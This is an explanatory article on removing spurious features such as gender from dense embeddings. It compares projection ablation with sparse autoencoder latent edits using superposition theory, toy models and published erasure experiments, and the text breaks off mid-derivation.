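# Why removing one direction from a dense embedding can damage causal features, and whether sparse autoencoder latents do better

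## What does it mean to remove a spurious feature from an embedding?

An embedding is a vector of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent an input, such as a word, document or image. Most embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries and are dense, meaning that most entries are nonzero. Inputs with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, so search engines and text classifiers can work with the vectors instead of the raw text. But the vectors also carry attributes that interfere with these uses. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) list language, source, genre, publication venue, writing style and author identity, and point out that such attributes can place unrelated documents close together and documents about the same events far apart.

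Concept erasure means trying to remove an unwanted attribute from a model's embeddings. The simplest method deletes one direction from the vector space. This may also remove information that a classifier should use, and some researchers think that sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, can remove the attribute while losing less of that information. To judge that claim, we need to be clear about what a direction represents and what counts as removal.

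### Features as directions

A "feature" here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admit in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, and they hold their own tentatively. Erasure depends on their further assumption that each feature has a fixed direction, and that an input with the feature gets a multiple of that direction added to its embedding. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Only the step from features to embedding has to be linear. A model may need many nonlinear layers to work out whether a biography describes a woman.

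In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the linear representation hypothesis and write it as an approximate equality. The approximation can be rough. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) found that gender in a standard set of word vectors occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. A single "gender direction" is therefore a simplification, but a useful one, because it lets us describe the damage from deleting a direction with simple geometry.

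Researchers usually check whether an embedding contains an attribute by training a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from embeddings. The probe has a weight vector w and an offset c, and it predicts that the attribute is present in an embedding x when w·x + c is positive. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a neural classifier as an encoder, which produces the embedding, followed by one last linear layer. That last layer, called the head, has the same form as a probe, but it makes the classifier's decisions, while a probe is added by a researcher and plays no part in them. A successful probe for gender therefore shows that gender can be read from the embedding, but not whether the head uses it. Shi and colleagues note that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random, untrained weights.

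### Professors and nurses

The running example comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 English-language biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each biography's opening sentence names the person's occupation, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest of the text, which usually also reveals the person's gender through first names and pronouns.

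De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of deleting those words. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, and the gap in the classifiers' results between men and women in the same occupation shrank but did not disappear. With embeddings made by averaging word vectors, the correlation between the size of that gap and the share of women in the occupation fell from 0.86 to 0.71. Evidently other words also indicate gender, which is a reason to intervene on the embedding instead of the text.

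In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used these biographies to construct a worst case. They kept two occupations and trained a head only on male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts the label perfectly in that training set, so a head that learns gender can fit the labels as well as one that learns profession. They then tested the head on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

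A causal feature is one that the task's correct answer depends on, such as content about lecturing or patient care. A spurious feature, in this case gender, predicts the label in the training data even though the correct answer does not depend on it.

Papers use the word "causal" in different senses, which can mislead. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, call a feature "concept-causal" when changing the unwanted concept would change the feature. If gender is the unwanted concept, their concept-causal features are the gender features, which is nearly the opposite of the usage above. Marks and colleagues call a feature "causally implicated" in a model's behaviour when intervening on the feature changes the output. By this definition, gender is both causally implicated and spurious in a biased classifier.

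### Deleting a direction

Let u be the direction of the profession feature and v the direction of the gender feature, both of length one. Leaving every other feature aside, the embedding of a biography is

x = a·u + b·v

The numbers a and b measure how strongly each feature is present in a given biography, while the directions u and v are the same for all biographies. The cosine between u and v is ρ = u·v, which is zero when they are perpendicular.

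Projection ablation deletes the whole component of the embedding along v:

x′ = x − (v·x)v

The dot product v·x measures how far x extends along v. Multiplying v by this number gives the component of x along v, and subtracting that component leaves an embedding with no extent along v. This holds for every input, whatever its gender or profession.

Substituting the expression for x gives the reading v·x = b + ρa. If the two directions are perpendicular, the reading is b, and the subtraction removes only the gender term. Otherwise the reading also includes ρa, a contribution from profession called interference, and the subtraction removes that too. Ravfogel and colleagues observe that, among the comparable projections that disable a given probe, the perpendicular one moves the embeddings least. But even that projection can remove part of the profession term.

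A variant, mean ablation, replaces the component along v with its average instead of with zero. If m is the average of v·x over some reference set of inputs, the formula becomes

x′ = x − (v·x − m)v

Kiepura and colleagues use this form to delete directions from document embeddings. They subtract the average embedding, project, and add the average back. Both versions erase every difference between inputs along v, and their results differ by the constant vector m·v. A newly trained probe can adjust its offset to account for that constant, but an existing head is already fixed, so its score shifts by m(w·v) on every biography. A large enough shift will make it classify borderline nurses as professors. When m is far from zero, setting the component to zero also moves every embedding into a region where the head had few or no training examples. This displacement may cause some of the harm attributed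 to removing a feature.

### Three aims and their measures

"Removing gender from the embedding" can mean making gender unpredictable from the embedding, stopping a particular classifier from using gender, or removing gender while leaving everything else intact. An edit can succeed at one and fail at another, and much of the apparent disagreement about erasure methods seems to come from people measuring different ones.

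Removing a feature can mean making it unpredictable from the embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues call an attribute "linearly guarded" when no linear classifier can predict it better than by always guessing the most common value. In one experiment, they ran 35 rounds of training a gender probe on word vectors and projecting out its direction. A linear classifier's accuracy for gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole, so gender might be linearly unpredictable across all biographies but still predictable among those of nurses.

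Leakage, the information about the feature that remains after the edit, is usually measured by a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For gender, this is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen woman's biography above a randomly chosen man's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probe must be trained anew, since the old one may fail only because the edit deleted the direction it used. Kiepura and colleagues train one linear probe and one small neural network on edited embeddings of documents not used to fit the edit, which seems the right standard.

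Stopping a classifier from using gender is a less demanding aim. The head's score is a(w·u) + b(w·v) + c, so a head whose weights are perpendicular to v gives the same score whatever b is, even if a probe can easily recover gender from the embedding. Testing whether a classifier uses gender requires data in which gender and profession are uncorrelated, which the balanced set provides. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. Marks and colleagues also report how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender. The table lists their two unedited classifiers, built on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, between two hypothetical extremes.

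| Classifier, tested on the balanced set | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by gender alone | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-70M, before any edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, before any edit | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Decides by profession, without error | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Since the four groups are equal in size, we can infer from the first two columns that the Pythia classifier is right on about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of male nurses and female professors. Marks and colleagues had therefore trained a fairly good gender classifier, which is not apparent from its 61.9% accuracy on profession alone.

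Preservation is the hardest aim to measure because there is no complete list of the other features that should survive. Kumar and colleagues give it priority. In practice, they would accept some leftover trace of the unwanted concept, but not the loss of task features that correlate with it. The standard proxy for preservation is accuracy on the intended task, here profession, which misses damage to any feature the task does not need. Accuracy also depends on whether the researcher retrains the head after the edit. A drop that persists after retraining is better evidence of real loss than one that disappears, which suggests that the information survived in a form the old head could not use. The term collateral damage covers both outcomes when they affect features other than the target.

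No single number separates the three aims. Worst-group accuracy falls if the classifier still relies on gender, and it also falls if the edit has wrecked profession. A match with gender of 50% is what an unbiased classifier achieves, and what a coin achieves too. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses a normalised score,

(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the edit, A_abl its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means that the edit closed the whole gap. This is convenient for ranking methods, but a timid edit that leaves gender partly in use can earn the same score as a thorough one that damages profession. The aims also come apart in practice. Kiepura and colleagues found that document embeddings can become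 more useful for semantic tasks while the unwanted attribute remains recoverable, and that suppressing the attribute further does not necessarily help.

### The argument for editing latents

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a direction and an activation, which is the amount of that direction in the sum for a given input. A latent edit changes one activation, usually to zero, and adjusts the embedding to match.

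Premise 1: Dense embeddings store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so some feature directions overlap.

Premise 2: Where directions overlap, deleting the direction of a spurious feature also removes part of the causal features.

Premise 3: The latents of a sparse autoencoder isolate features from one another.

Conclusion: Editing the latent for a spurious feature therefore does less damage to causal features than deleting the feature's direction.

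The first two premises have clear support in the literature, though some papers state them more carefully than others. Elhage and colleagues remark in a footnote that under superposition "one can't simply remove a direction", even a known feature direction. They were concerned with finding further features after the removal, and they gave no estimate of the harm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, go further and write that changing one direction "will always have a non-zero projection onto other feature directions". This is too strong because, as Shi and colleagues point out, having more features than dimensions guarantees only that at least one pair of directions overlaps, not that every feature overlaps another. Whether gender overlaps with profession in a particular model, and by how much, has to be measured. Premise 2 also assumes that the deleted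 direction is v. In practice, researchers have to estimate v from data in which gender and profession go together, and an estimate that leans towards profession would cause damage even if u and v were perpendicular.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way of training sparse autoencoders, states this premise particularly confidently. It claims that a high score on the *SAEBench* test indicates that the spurious attribute sits in dedicated latents and is "surgically removable without collateral damage to the target concept". But the score measures a gain in accuracy on one task. Isolation of the attribute in dedicated latents is one possible explanation for that gain, and the score does not test for collateral damage. Shi and colleagues are more cautious and speak only of "candidate units" for separating an unwanted cue from task-relevant information.

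Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A latent's direction lies in the same crowded space as u and v. If the gender latent's direction overlaps with the profession direction, subtracting a multiple of it changes the profession reading too, just as projection does. The argument works only if the latent directions overlap less than the feature directions did, or if the edit subtracts a better-judged amount from each biography.

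## Why do features overlap in a dense embedding?

A space with d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, so storing more than d features (superposition) forces some of them to overlap, which causes interference. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model, a small network, to find out when the extra features are worth the interference.

### The toy model

The network takes a list of m feature values, compresses it into d numbers, and tries to recover the list. In the usual notation for this model, x is the list of feature values and h is the embedding:

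h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ of feature i, so h has the same form as the biography embedding a·u + b·v, with m terms instead of two. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction. The list b holds one adjustable offset per feature, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Written out, the output for feature i is

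ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Elhage and colleagues set each feature value to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drew it at random between 0 and 1. They then trained the network to minimise the squared error of its output, weighting errors on more important features more heavily. Without the ReLU, the network kept the d most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as most features were active on most inputs. But when the features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

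When features are sparse, overlap causes little error because a feature that is absent from an input adds no interference. The ReLU removes negative interference. A negative offset also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the signal. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, made part of this argument rigorous by proving upper and lower bounds on the error that become tight when inputs are very sparse.

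### Antipodal pairs

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With W = [1, −1], the embedding is the single number h = x₁ − x₂, and the two features point in opposite directions along one axis. They form an antipodal pair, with a cosine similarity of −1.

Shi and colleagues work through this case for features that are either present (1) or absent (0), each independently with probability p. If only one is present, the sign of h identifies it and the output is correct. If both are present, which happens with probability p², they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. This produces two errors, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the axis is instead reserved for the first feature and the output for the second is always 0, the expected error is p. Sharing the axis therefore gives a lower expected error whenever p is below one half. For features that are each present in 5%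 of inputs, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

Recovering either feature well requires the nonlinearity, because the best linear reading explains only half of the feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that a nonlinear reader recovers almost perfectly. Projecting out the axis would delete both features.

In a plane, three features can be placed at 120° to one another, with cosines of −1/2, and the ReLU still recovers any one of them exactly when it occurs alone. If all three occur with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, antipodal pairs, which fit two features into each dimension, were the most common arrangement over a wide range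 of sparsity levels. They suspect that such regular arrangements are partly an artifact of the toy model.

### How much overlap is unavoidable?

Overlaps as large as cosines of −1 and −1/2 come from very small spaces. In high dimensions, many directions can be almost perpendicular to each other. Constructions based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about compressing sets of points, show that the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d if we allow cosines up to a small fixed value. Even random directions are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine between two of them averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is about 0.036 for an embedding with 768 dimensions.

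The Welch bound limits how far any arrangement can improve on this. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, with m larger than d, the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs is at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

Shi and colleagues sketch a short proof. They put the dot products of all pairs of vectors, including each vector with itself, into an m-by-m table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues sum to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The squared eigenvalues therefore sum to at least m²/d, and this sum equals the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting m for the diagonal leaves at least m(m − d)/d, shared among m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the bound.

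If 768 dimensions hold 16,384 features, the bound is about 0.035, which corresponds to an angle of 88°. Random directions average 0.036, already close to the best possible average. Once the number of features is well above d, adding more barely changes the bound, which rises only to 0.036 with a million features.

Small overlaps can still add up when many features are active at once. With 16,384 features, the squared cosines between one feature and all the others sum to at least 20 on average. If all the others were active at full strength, and the signs of the overlaps were random, the interference would be more than four times as large as the signal. With 50 others active, it would be about a quarter of the signal. An embedding can hold this many features readably only if few of them are active at once.

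### Why the typical pair is a poor guide

For erasure, we need to know the overlap between two particular features, and we can't infer much about that from an average over 134 million pairs. Even among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the most overlapping pair should have a cosine of roughly 0.2. Training also does not place features at random.

In the toy model, the directions that features get depend on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that the network gives correlated features perpendicular directions when there is enough room. With less room, it puts them close together, and with even less, it merges them into one direction. Features that rarely occur together tend to get opposing directions, because their interference seldom does harm. A hierarchy is an extreme case of correlation, since "nurse" never applies where "health worker" does not.

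*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that the data can strongly influence which features overlap. The paper reports ten training runs for each of several conditions and compares the features' pairwise cosines across runs. With uncorrelated inputs, the cosines from different runs had a correlation of only about 0.17, so which features overlapped was mostly a matter of chance. When correlations extended across all the inputs, the correlation between runs rose to between 0.80 and 0.92.

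Those correlations were synthetic, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used real text. Each of its 10,000 features was the presence of a common word in a Wikipedia passage, and a toy-model network had to compress the list of words and then recover it. With only 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. "Christmas" lay near the months it occurs with, so "December" helped the network recover "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with the surrounding words present than from the word alone.

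*Spectral Superposition* (2026) draws a related distinction between incidental and structural interference. In structural interference, features share a subspace because the relationship between them matters. In the paper's example, the features of a hand game share one subspace, and the features of a coin share another that is perpendicular to the first. Changing a coin feature perturbs the other coin features but not the hand-game features, so the paper's claim that modifying one feature "inevitably perturbs others" is true here only within each group.

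Co-occurrence explains only part of the overlap in a large trained model. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 32,000 directions that a sparse autoencoder found in the embeddings of DINOv2, an image model. Most pairs overlapped little, though some directions formed tight clusters and a few pairs were nearly opposite, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. How often two directions were active together predicted their overlap only weakly, with a correlation of 0.28. The 100 directions most important to a given task overlapped with one another more than randomly chosen ones did. This is more worrying for erasure, because a biased head relies on both gender and profession, so their directions may well overlap in this way.

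Gender and nursing appear together in ordinary text, which could make their directions overlap more than the 0.035 of a typical pair. But gender is also a very common feature, and common features get more room in the toy model. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a plane more frequent, the other four moved away from it. These effects oppose each other, so I doubt anyone could predict ρ without measuring it.

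### Are trained models in superposition?

In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained model. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, concede that there is "no direct way to measure" how much superposition a trained model contains, so the evidence for superposition in these models is indirect.

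Superposition originally gained support as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which are single units that respond to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues explain that such neurons do not establish superposition. If two features lie on perpendicular neuron axes and both are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the features remain perpendicular and do not interfere with each other. Training can also produce polysemantic neurons in networks with more dimensions than features.

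Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) made the most direct measurement of feature overlap in language models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They examined the final matrix, which turns an embedding into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word), in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia). The matrix has one row per token, and they treated each row as a feature direction. They found that the mean squared overlap falls roughly in proportion to 1/d, as expected for well-spread directions, and concluded that language models are in strong superposition.

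The evidence is convincing for the final layer, partly because overlap there is unavoidable. A model with more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions cannot give every token its own perpendicular direction. The rows are also spread out instead of bunched together or close to zero, which is the informative result. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis treats tokens as the features and does not measure the intermediate layers. Gender and profession are not tokens, and classifiers often read earlier layers.

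*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure superposition. It estimates an effective number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder spreads its activation over its latents, then divides this by the number of neurons. A ratio above 1 indicates superposition. In toy models, the estimate has a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer. In compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the ratio stayed at or below 1, probably because the inputs were not sparse, so a narrow network does not necessarily use superposition.

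Proxies for superposition can disagree. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct image classifiers more accurately when the classifiers have been trained to resist adversarial attacks, and took this as a sign of reduced superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that the same kind of training can increase their proxy, the effective number of features. Using sparse autoencoders as evidence of superposition is also circular, because superposition is supposed to justify using them.

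There is less evidence for embeddings themselves. Shi and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues, who proved in 2018 that, under a model of text generation, the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. The DINOv2 study adds evidence from an image model, but it also relies on a sparse autoencoder. Neither result covers vectors that summarise a whole document. Such a vector has to represent everything the document mentions, so more of its features are probably active at once than in the vector of a single word, which would weaken the case for overlap based on the toy model.

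Premise 1 is very likely true of large language models, because they distinguish far more things than they have dimensions. It is a reasonable guess for document embeddings. But inferring a fixed set of overlapping directions from having more things to distinguish than dimensions requires three assumptions.

One assumption is linearity, which means that each feature corresponds to a single direction. Some researchers have found that language models represent days and months as circles in two-dimensional subspaces, which may be a counterexample. However, Prieto and colleagues obtained a circle of months from one-direction features whose correlations follow the calendar.

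It is also uncertain whether features are sparse. Fel and colleagues found three directions that were active across their entire dataset and encoded position within the image. Gender isn't sparse in the biographies either, since nearly all of them reveal it.

The last assumption is that there is a definite set of true features to find. Shi and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction cannot establish this, because different sets of directions can account for the same embeddings. Researchers can avoid this problem for gender by defining it with labels. They have no complete list of labels for everything that makes a biography sound like a nurse's, so the direction u, and therefore the overlap ρ, depends partly on how they divide up that content.

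## How much of a causal feature does removing one direction destroy?

Although ρ is hard to predict, its effect on a deletion is easy to calculate. Projection ablation subtracts each vector's component along the gender direction v. The profession direction u has a component of ρ along v, so the deletion turns u into

u′ = u − ρv

The squared length of u′ is u·u − 2ρ(u·v) + ρ²(v·v). Since u and v have length one and u·v = ρ, this equals 1 − 2ρ² + ρ², which gives

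‖u′‖² = 1 − ρ²

Deleting v therefore removes a fraction ρ² of the profession feature's squared length, whether ρ is positive or negative. The variance that profession contributes to the embeddings falls by the same fraction.

| Cosine ρ | Angle between u and v | Squared length lost | Length remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 88° | 0.12% | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 4% | 0.980 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 0.866 |
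| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 0.436 |
| −1 | 180° | 100% | 0 |

With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a typical pair has a cosine of about 0.035, and the most overlapping pair of random directions has one of about 0.2.

### What a fixed classifier loses

Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and that a biography has both features at strength one, so x = u + v. A reader, meaning anything that takes a dot product with the embedding to measure a feature, might use u itself as its weights. Before the edit it gives

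u·x = a + ρb = 1.5

After the edit, the gender term is gone and the profession term is smaller:

u·x′ = a(1 − ρ²) = 0.75

If the biography had contained only the profession feature, the reading would have been 1. The edit halves the reading from 1.5 to 0.75. Of that drop, 0.5 is the interference we wanted to remove, and the other 0.25 is damage to the profession feature.

Biographies with the same profession strength and gender strengths of 1, 0 and −1 give readings of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 before the edit. Afterwards, all three give 0.75. The reader no longer responds to gender, but it also underestimates profession, which matters if its decision threshold stays the same. A head that predicts "nurse" for readings above 0.8 would correctly classify the first two biographies before the edit and none of the three after it.

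Real heads need not read along u. For a head with weights w, the edit changes the score by −(v·x)(w·v), so a head whose weights are perpendicular to v gives the same score as before, however much u and v overlap. One such head has the weights

w = (u − ρv) / (1 − ρ²)

and reads a exactly, because w·u = 1 and w·v = 0. At the other extreme, a head that relies heavily on v will change many of its decisions even if ρ is zero. The quantity ρ² tells us what happened to the embedding, and we also need to know the head's weights to work out what happened to the classifier.

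### When refitting helps

In the example, the edited reading is 0.75a for every biography, so a newly trained head can recover a by multiplying the reading by 4/3. With two features and no noise, retraining the head restores the profession signal completely for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, because the deletion weakens the signal without destroying any information about profession. At −1 or 1, the deletion removes u entirely, so retraining cannot recover the signal.

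Noise makes recovery imperfect, because scaling up the weakened signal also scales up the noise. If the embedding has random noise of variance σ² in every direction, the refitted estimate of a has variance σ²/(1 − ρ²). That is a third more than σ² when ρ is 0.5, and over five times as much when ρ is 0.9. Statisticians call 1/(1 − ρ²) the variance inflation factor, and it appears in ordinary regression whenever two predictors are correlated. A linear reader that must report profession correctly whatever the gender has this higher variance even without deletion, because it has to ignore v anyway. Deletion substantially hurts a refitted reader only when gender varies little compared with the noise, because reading along v would then have removed more error from noise than it added from gender.

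*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a more general result about refitting. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear head retrained without regularisation makes exactly the same predictions after either one, however they rearrange the rest of the embedding, provided the best fit is unique. This is because an invertible linear map converts one edited dataset into the other, so a new head can compensate for the difference.

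This equivalence generally fails if training penalises large weights. A head needs a weight vector of length at least 1/√(1 − ρ²) to read a at full strength after the deletion. That minimum is 1.15 at ρ = 0.5 but 7.1 at ρ = 0.99, and the penalty will push the head towards a weaker reading. The equivalence also fails for a head that stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues point out that retraining is typically infeasible for language models, so the fixed case is usually the relevant one for edits inside these models.

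### One direction among hundreds

Removing one direction weakens every feature that overlaps it, but usually very slightly. If the cosine between a feature and the removed direction is 0.035, the feature's signal at a fixed readout falls from 1 to 0.9988. I don't expect the usual accuracy measures to detect that change.

The losses add up across features. The squared cosines between one of the 16,384 features and all the others sum to at least 20 on average, so deleting one direction can remove as much squared length as 20 whole features contain. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) use the average of this sum in an upper bound on how much editing one feature distorts a model's output. But the loss is spread over more than 16,000 features, and a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses probably depends on only a small fraction of them.

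Deleting r perpendicular directions from a d-dimensional embedding removes, on average, r/d of a randomly oriented feature's squared length, because the squared components along d perpendicular directions add up to the squared length and each has the same average. Deleting 32 of 768 directions therefore removes about 4%. Removing 25% would take 192 directions on average, but deleting one direction removes that much from a feature whose cosine with it is 0.5.

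In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional embeddings, used grammatical information to predict words. As a control, they deleted random directions from the embeddings and passed the result to the unchanged word-prediction layer.

| Random directions deleted | Share of 768 dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
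| 22 | 3% | 94.00% | 93.86% |
| 36 | 5% | 94.00% | 93.75% |
| 133 | 17% | 94.00% | 92.56% |
| 264 | 34% | 94.12% | 89.65% |
| 585 | 76% | 94.12% | 56.47% |
| 738 | 96% | 94.12% | 12.31% |

Removing a third of the space reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points. The task was easy because the word to be predicted was visible in the input. But when Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting 240 random directions still reduced accuracy only from 57.0% to 54.6%. The word-prediction layer could evidently lose many directions with little effect, and the damage became severe only when most of the space was gone.

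*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports similar evidence for document embeddings. It describes two linear erasers, one fitted to remove the difference between congressional bills and newspaper articles, and the other between two sources of legal summaries. Because each eraser handles only two sources, it deletes a single direction. The researchers applied both to embeddings from two models on unrelated legal and news search benchmarks, and the average quality of the top ten results did not fall. This rules out widespread damage, but an average could hide a serious loss in a few features.

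### Sensitive readers

The number of directions deleted is a poor guide to the damage when whatever uses the embedding depends heavily on those particular directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments with methods that delete one direction per grammatical class. One of them, mean projection, deletes the direction from the average embedding of all other words to the average embedding of words in the class.

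Deleting 12 such directions for broad parts of speech reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9%. Deleting 45 for finer parts of speech, about 6% of the space, reduced it to 65.4%. Deleting the same numbers of random directions lowered it by less than 0.3 points. Those 45 directions did far more harm than 264 random ones had done in the earlier study.

Much of this harm may come from removing part-of-speech information that the model was using to predict words, rather than from collateral damage. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the grammatical labels separately, accuracy returned to about 97%. However, that test involves some retraining, which can also repair the kind of damage that refitting fixes. Similarly, a biased profession classifier depends on gender, so deleting v will change many of its predictions, and we cannot tell from the size of the change alone how much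 of the profession feature was also removed.

Removing a single direction sometimes clearly harms the intended task. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and only 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box that often accompanied the timestamp. When they suppressed the estimated timestamp direction, accuracy dropped sharply on clean photographs, which have no timestamps or boxes, so the edit must have disturbed something else that the classifier needed. When they first trained the direction to be perpendicular to those of the other concepts, the edited classifier did well on both clean photographs and ones with timestamps. Part of the original overlap between the timestamp direction and the others may have come from estimating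 it on correlated data, which is a separate source of damage.

### Removing one half of an antipodal pair

In a small artificial network, researchers can set how much features overlap and see exactly what deleting a direction does. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to recover 16 features compressed into 4 dimensions. Each feature appeared independently in 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The researchers gave features A and B opposite directions, assigned random directions to the other 14, and kept all 16 directions fixed while training the output layer. A ReLU at the output allowed two features to be read from one axis, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

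They then compared ways of removing B in 30 such networks. The table gives the AUROC for detecting B from its own output.

| Intervention | B's AUROC | Mean squared error for A | Mean squared error for all 15 other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| Fitted linear eraser (LEACE) | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Multiply B's output weights and bias by 1/17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
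| Train B's output to stay near zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Deleting B's direction more than doubled the error for A. Given how often and how strongly A is present, a network that always output zero for A would have an expected error of about 0.041. After the deletion, the networks did no better than this on A, as the formula predicts for ρ = −1.

We can work out from the averages that error on the other 14 features rose much less, by about 15%, even though removing one direction from a four-dimensional space takes away a quarter of a random vector's squared length on average. Lost squared length does not translate directly into error, because the networks' outputs for these features were already rather inaccurate, and the deletion removed interference from A and B along with part of the signal.

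Rescaling B's output left A unharmed because A's output does not use B's weights. It made B's output small, but the AUROC stayed at 0.853, so it did not remove B in any strong sense. Training B's output to stay near zero hid B more effectively, also without harming A. Yet when Samanta and colleagues restored a single number, the bias of B's output, the AUROC rose again to 0.820. The harmless options in the table suppress the network's output for B, but they don't make B unreadable from the embedding, as deletion does.

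The experiment imposed the antipodal geometry, so it shows what happens when two directions coincide but not how often they do. To measure how often, Samanta and colleagues ran a separate set of 1,200 training runs in which the networks learned their own directions. They varied the sparsity of the features, the number of dimensions (2, 4, 8 or 16) and how often A and B could occur together. Whenever an input would have contained both, they removed one with a fixed probability. They counted a pair as antipodal if its cosine was below −0.9.

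| Probability of removing one feature when both occur | Antipodal runs, out of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 5.4% |
| 0.25 | 61 | 25.4% |
| 0.5 | 76 | 31.7% |
| 0.75 | 89 | 37.1% |
| 1 | 116 | 48.3% |

An antipodal pair was uncommon when A and B were independent, but appeared in nearly half the runs when they never occurred together. This fits the earlier finding that features which rarely co-occur tend to get opposing directions. The manipulation also made A and B rarer, as Samanta and colleagues note, so it doesn't isolate the effect of co-occurrence. Still, the causal features most at risk of severe damage may be those that almost never appear alongside the spurious one, such as white shirts if we delete the direction for black shirts. Gender and profession occur in every combination, so they are less likely to get exactly opposite directions.

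### Keeping u while deleting v

Projection ablation subtracts (b + ρa)v from the embedding, which is too much when ρa is positive and too little when it is negative. A better edit would subtract exactly b·v and leave a·u untouched. A linear map can do this as long as u and v are not parallel:

x″ = x − (q·x)v, where q = (v − ρu) / (1 − ρ²)

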